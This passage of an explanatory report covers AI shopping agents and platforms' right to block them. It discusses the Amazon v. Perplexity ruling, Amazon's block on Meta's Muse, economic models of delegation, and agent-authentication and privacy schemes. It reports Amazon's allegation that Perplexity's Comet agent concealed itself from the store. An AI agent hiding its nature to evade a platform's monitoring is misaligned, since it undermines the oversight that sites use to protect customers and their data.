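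Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing its AI agent and argued that a store has to know when an agent is at work to monitor it and protect customers' data. Amazon sued a few days later. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

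Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated that the decision was close, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

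An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, first suspended that order and then cancelled it on August 4. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows:

1. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one who does so.
2. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They receive screenshots from the user's machine and send instructions back to it.
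3. The user is therefore the one who enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.
4. Any doubt counts against liability because the act is mainly a criminal law. Amazon's reading could even make customers criminals for helping Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No ruling on the complaint has been reported.

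The August ruling is narrow. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself be accessing the site. That matters for Muse and dots because their browsers run in the cloud, so machines belonging to the provider or its suppliers contact the shop's site. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable under the act because it kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to the messages. An assistant on a home computer looks more like Comet, and may have a stronger legal position as well as better privacy.

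### The blocks spread

Amazon began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, first reported the block. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Websites have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to turn away automated visitors, but the file must list each visitor by name. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Muse did not provide a name that Amazon could list.

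Amazon also complained that Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta does store them, but says the agent itself cannot see them.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts, and Delta stops them from booking tickets, according to Neely. The booking service Resy has banned bots outright because agents were swarming its restaurants, according to Faisal's *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (2026).

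According to Pattison and colleagues, X's head of product threatened to ban any user who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation. A banned user loses the account and everything stored in it, which can be worse than a failed errand, so an assistant should check a site's rules before signing in.

### Why companies refuse agents

**Security and fraud.** Banks often detect thieves by noticing an unfamiliar machine, an odd hour or mechanical clicking. A legitimate assistant working at 3 am looks much the same, so if banks start ignoring those signals, thieves benefit. The NebuSec researchers gained access to passwords stored on a Muse machine, which makes the banks' caution understandable. Amazon's evidence in court was weaker. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and that only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

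An assistant can open hundreds of pages for each one its user would have read, and the website pays for the extra computing. In 2000 a court stopped an auction-comparison company from crawling eBay, where its crawler made up about 1.5% of daily traffic.

Scalpers can use bots to take scarce tables or tickets the moment they appear, then resell them. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after tables (Jackson, 2026, *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*). An assistant that books one dinner for its user is not scalping, but if thousands of assistants check a restaurant's booking page every second, people without one will rarely get a table. The same could happen with medical appointments.

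Shopping assistants could reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, which exceeded $56 billion in 2024, because software that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product is less likely to be influenced by ads. Amazon also says agents give customers worse results because they bypass its personalised recommendations. The appeals court found only weak evidence that Amazon would lose customers as a result.

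A company that spent years building a shop and a customer base does not want another company to take over its customer relationships and perhaps charge a commission. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Muse, which plans to charge fees on sales, better than a home assistant that takes no payment from anyone.

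A platform that blocks assistants may be protecting its customers, its profits, or both. Amazon has its own shopping agents, and the companies that complain about being blocked also restrict access to some of their own services. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, restricts automated access in its terms.

### The argument for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues argue that today's rules treat a customer's agent the same way as a stranger's scraper. Most older bots did things no human visitor could do, to benefit whoever ran them, but a personal assistant can be limited to what its user is already entitled to do. It could also give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and secretaries, and make it easier for them to leave services they stay with mainly because leaving is inconvenient.

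They propose three principles:

- **Delegation:** if users may use a service, they should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. The agent needs no right of its own, because it exercises the user's.
- **Transparency:** websites should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for.
- **Proportional restriction:** a website should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means that works.

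Under the third principle, Resy could limit how often an agent checks for tables but would struggle to justify a total ban. The second principle would count against Perplexity, which chose not to have Comet disclose its agent.

The word "entitled" is the weak point in the argument. A shop could reply that it never gave customers an unconditional right to see its prices, only permission to visit the site themselves and see the advertisements that help pay for it. The argument is more convincing for a bank, a phone company or a clinic, where the customer already pays for the service and can't easily go elsewhere.

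### An economic model of who should decide

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the right more narrowly. The right must be revocable, and the agent must act as the user's representative, not as a new account holder. It covers only how the user does things they are already allowed to do. It doesn't permit defeating security checks, ignoring rate limits or exposing other people's data. It also differs from a right to move memories or other data to a new provider, because the account stays where it is.

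The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each invests before knowing how they will divide the gains. The user sets up instructions, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds its security. The model assumes that much of this investment is useless elsewhere and that no contract can fully cover it in advance. Afterwards the three split the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

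In a simplified example with invented numbers, delegated shopping would create $10 of value per user, and the provider must first spend $3.50 to adapt its agent.

When the platform controls access, it can refuse any agent, so the agent creates no value unless all three parties take part. Whichever party joins last adds the whole $10. Each party is last in a third of the possible joining orders, so each gets $3.33. The provider would lose money at that share, so it doesn't build the agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

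Under **user control**, the platform is not allowed to refuse the agent. Suppose the user and provider can now create $6 of value without the platform's active help. Averaged over the six orders in which the three parties could join, the provider's share rises to (6 + 10 + 10) ÷ 6, or $4.33, and the agent gets built. But suppose the agent also causes $2 of harm, mostly to others, that a 50-cent safeguard would prevent. If only 20 cents of that harm falls on the provider, the provider won't buy the safeguard.

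Under **certified delegation**, the platform must admit any agent that meets a checkable standard for authorisation, security, logging and restraint, and may refuse any other. The provider now buys the safeguard, because without it the share falls back to $3.33. After both costs, the provider still earns 33 cents.

| Regime | Does the provider build the agent? | Does it buy the safeguard? | Total gain after costs and harm |
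|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | No | – | $0 |
| User control | Yes | No | $4.50 |
| Certified delegation | Yes | Yes | $6.00 |

Zhang and Xu's main result is similar. Platform control discourages investment by users and providers, user control leads to too little spending on safety, and certification can do better than either. They illustrate this with simulations using parameters they chose, and do not estimate the effects in any real dispute.

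The ranking depends on the circumstances. In the example, certification cuts the platform's share from $3.33 to $1.33. If the platform also had to spend $2 on fraud checks for delegated shopping, it would refuse to allow it, and the gains would disappear. Zhang and Xu find platform control more attractive where the platform's own security, people's identities or the privacy of others matter most, as on a social network. User control does better where most of the value comes from the user's setup and the agent's skill.

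Certification also has to be accurate and affordable. A standard that costs millions to meet would favour Meta and OpenAI over a non-profit. A home assistant is hard to certify if its owner can rewrite it. A platform that helped write the standard could also use it to keep rivals out.

### Proving that an assistant acts for a real person

A website's operator may want to know which agent is visiting, whether a real person is behind it, and whether that person agreed to the task, each of which requires a different kind of proof.

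Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, which lets a website identify an agent but not its user. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key.

For the second, a company that already knows the user can vouch for them without naming them. Cloudflare has announced tokens for this purpose, called PACT, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. An older technique, the blind signature, shows how such a scheme can work. Suppose the user's email company vouches for them to a pump shop:

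1. The user's phone makes a random serial number, *m*, and disguises it by multiplying it by *rᵉ*, where *r* is another random number and *e* is public.
2. The email company checks that the account belongs to a real customer and signs the disguised number by raising it to a secret power, *d*. The powers *e* and *d* cancel out, so the result is *mᵈ* × *r*.
3. The phone divides by *r*. It now has *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a number the email company has never seen. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number, so nobody can work backwards to *d*.)
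4. The assistant gives *m* and the signature to the shop, which checks them and confirms that nobody has used that number before.

The shop learns that the email company vouches for somebody, and the email company never learns where the token was used. But the token doesn't prove that the user consented to this purchase. To prove consent, the phone can sign a short statement of what the assistant may do and until when, as in the payment mandates described earlier. It can sign with a new key for each website so that the keys can't be used to link one errand to another.

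A user can stay anonymous to a shop only until checkout, when the shop needs an address. A clinic has to know who its patient is, so the aim there is to stop anyone else from learning of the visit.

### How identity checks could become surveillance

Websites want to block one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same assistant. Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID" for this, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). A hashed identifier replaces the account name with a code. If every site receives the same code, the sites can combine their records into a history of one person's shopping, travel and medical bookings. Hashing also offers little protection if the code comes from something guessable, such as an email address, because anyone can hash a list of addresses and look for a match. A code calculated separately for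 each site with a secret key would let each site block an abusive user without helping sites combine their records.

Signed requests also create a privacy problem for people who run an assistant at home. Millions of Muse users can share Meta's key, but a key that belongs to one household identifies that household wherever it is used. To stay anonymous, people who run their own assistant would need a key shared by a large group, along with anonymous tokens.

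If nearly every website demanded a token, the companies that issue tokens would decide who can use the web through an agent. Someone who has no account with a large company, or whose account the company has closed, might not be able to get a token. Rijo reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

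### What European and American rules require

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires designated "gatekeepers", including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, to give users free and continuous access to data they have provided or generated on the platform. Users can authorise another company to receive this data. An assistant could therefore read its user's Amazon orders, but the rule doesn't require Amazon to let the assistant place orders.

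The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives similar rights over data from connected products. The owner of a smart dishwasher could have the machine's fault reports sent to an assistant, though not to Muse, because the act bars gatekeepers from receiving data this way. Competition law can go further in particular cases. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend WhatsApp terms that shut out rival AI chatbots.

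Banking comes closest to certified delegation. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must let licensed companies read a customer's payment account and start payments from it if the customer consents. The company has to identify itself, and the bank may refuse it access only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. The customer usually has to approve each payment with a security check, so the directive alone doesn't let an assistant make purchases while the customer sleeps.

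The United States has no general rule requiring websites to admit a customer's agent. The Ninth Circuit's decision removes one legal claim a website could bring in one set of circumstances, and courts elsewhere in the country need not follow it. A narrower rule applies in health care, where the 21st Century Cures Act requires certified medical record software to let patients fetch their records through an app of their choice. That would help an assistant read about Thursday's appointment but not reschedule it.

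A 2010 law entitles consumers to their bank account information and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote detailed rules to implement the law in 2024, and banks sued. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement of the rules while the bureau reconsidered them. The rules dealt with sharing data and would not have required JPMorgan to let an assistant sign in and move money.
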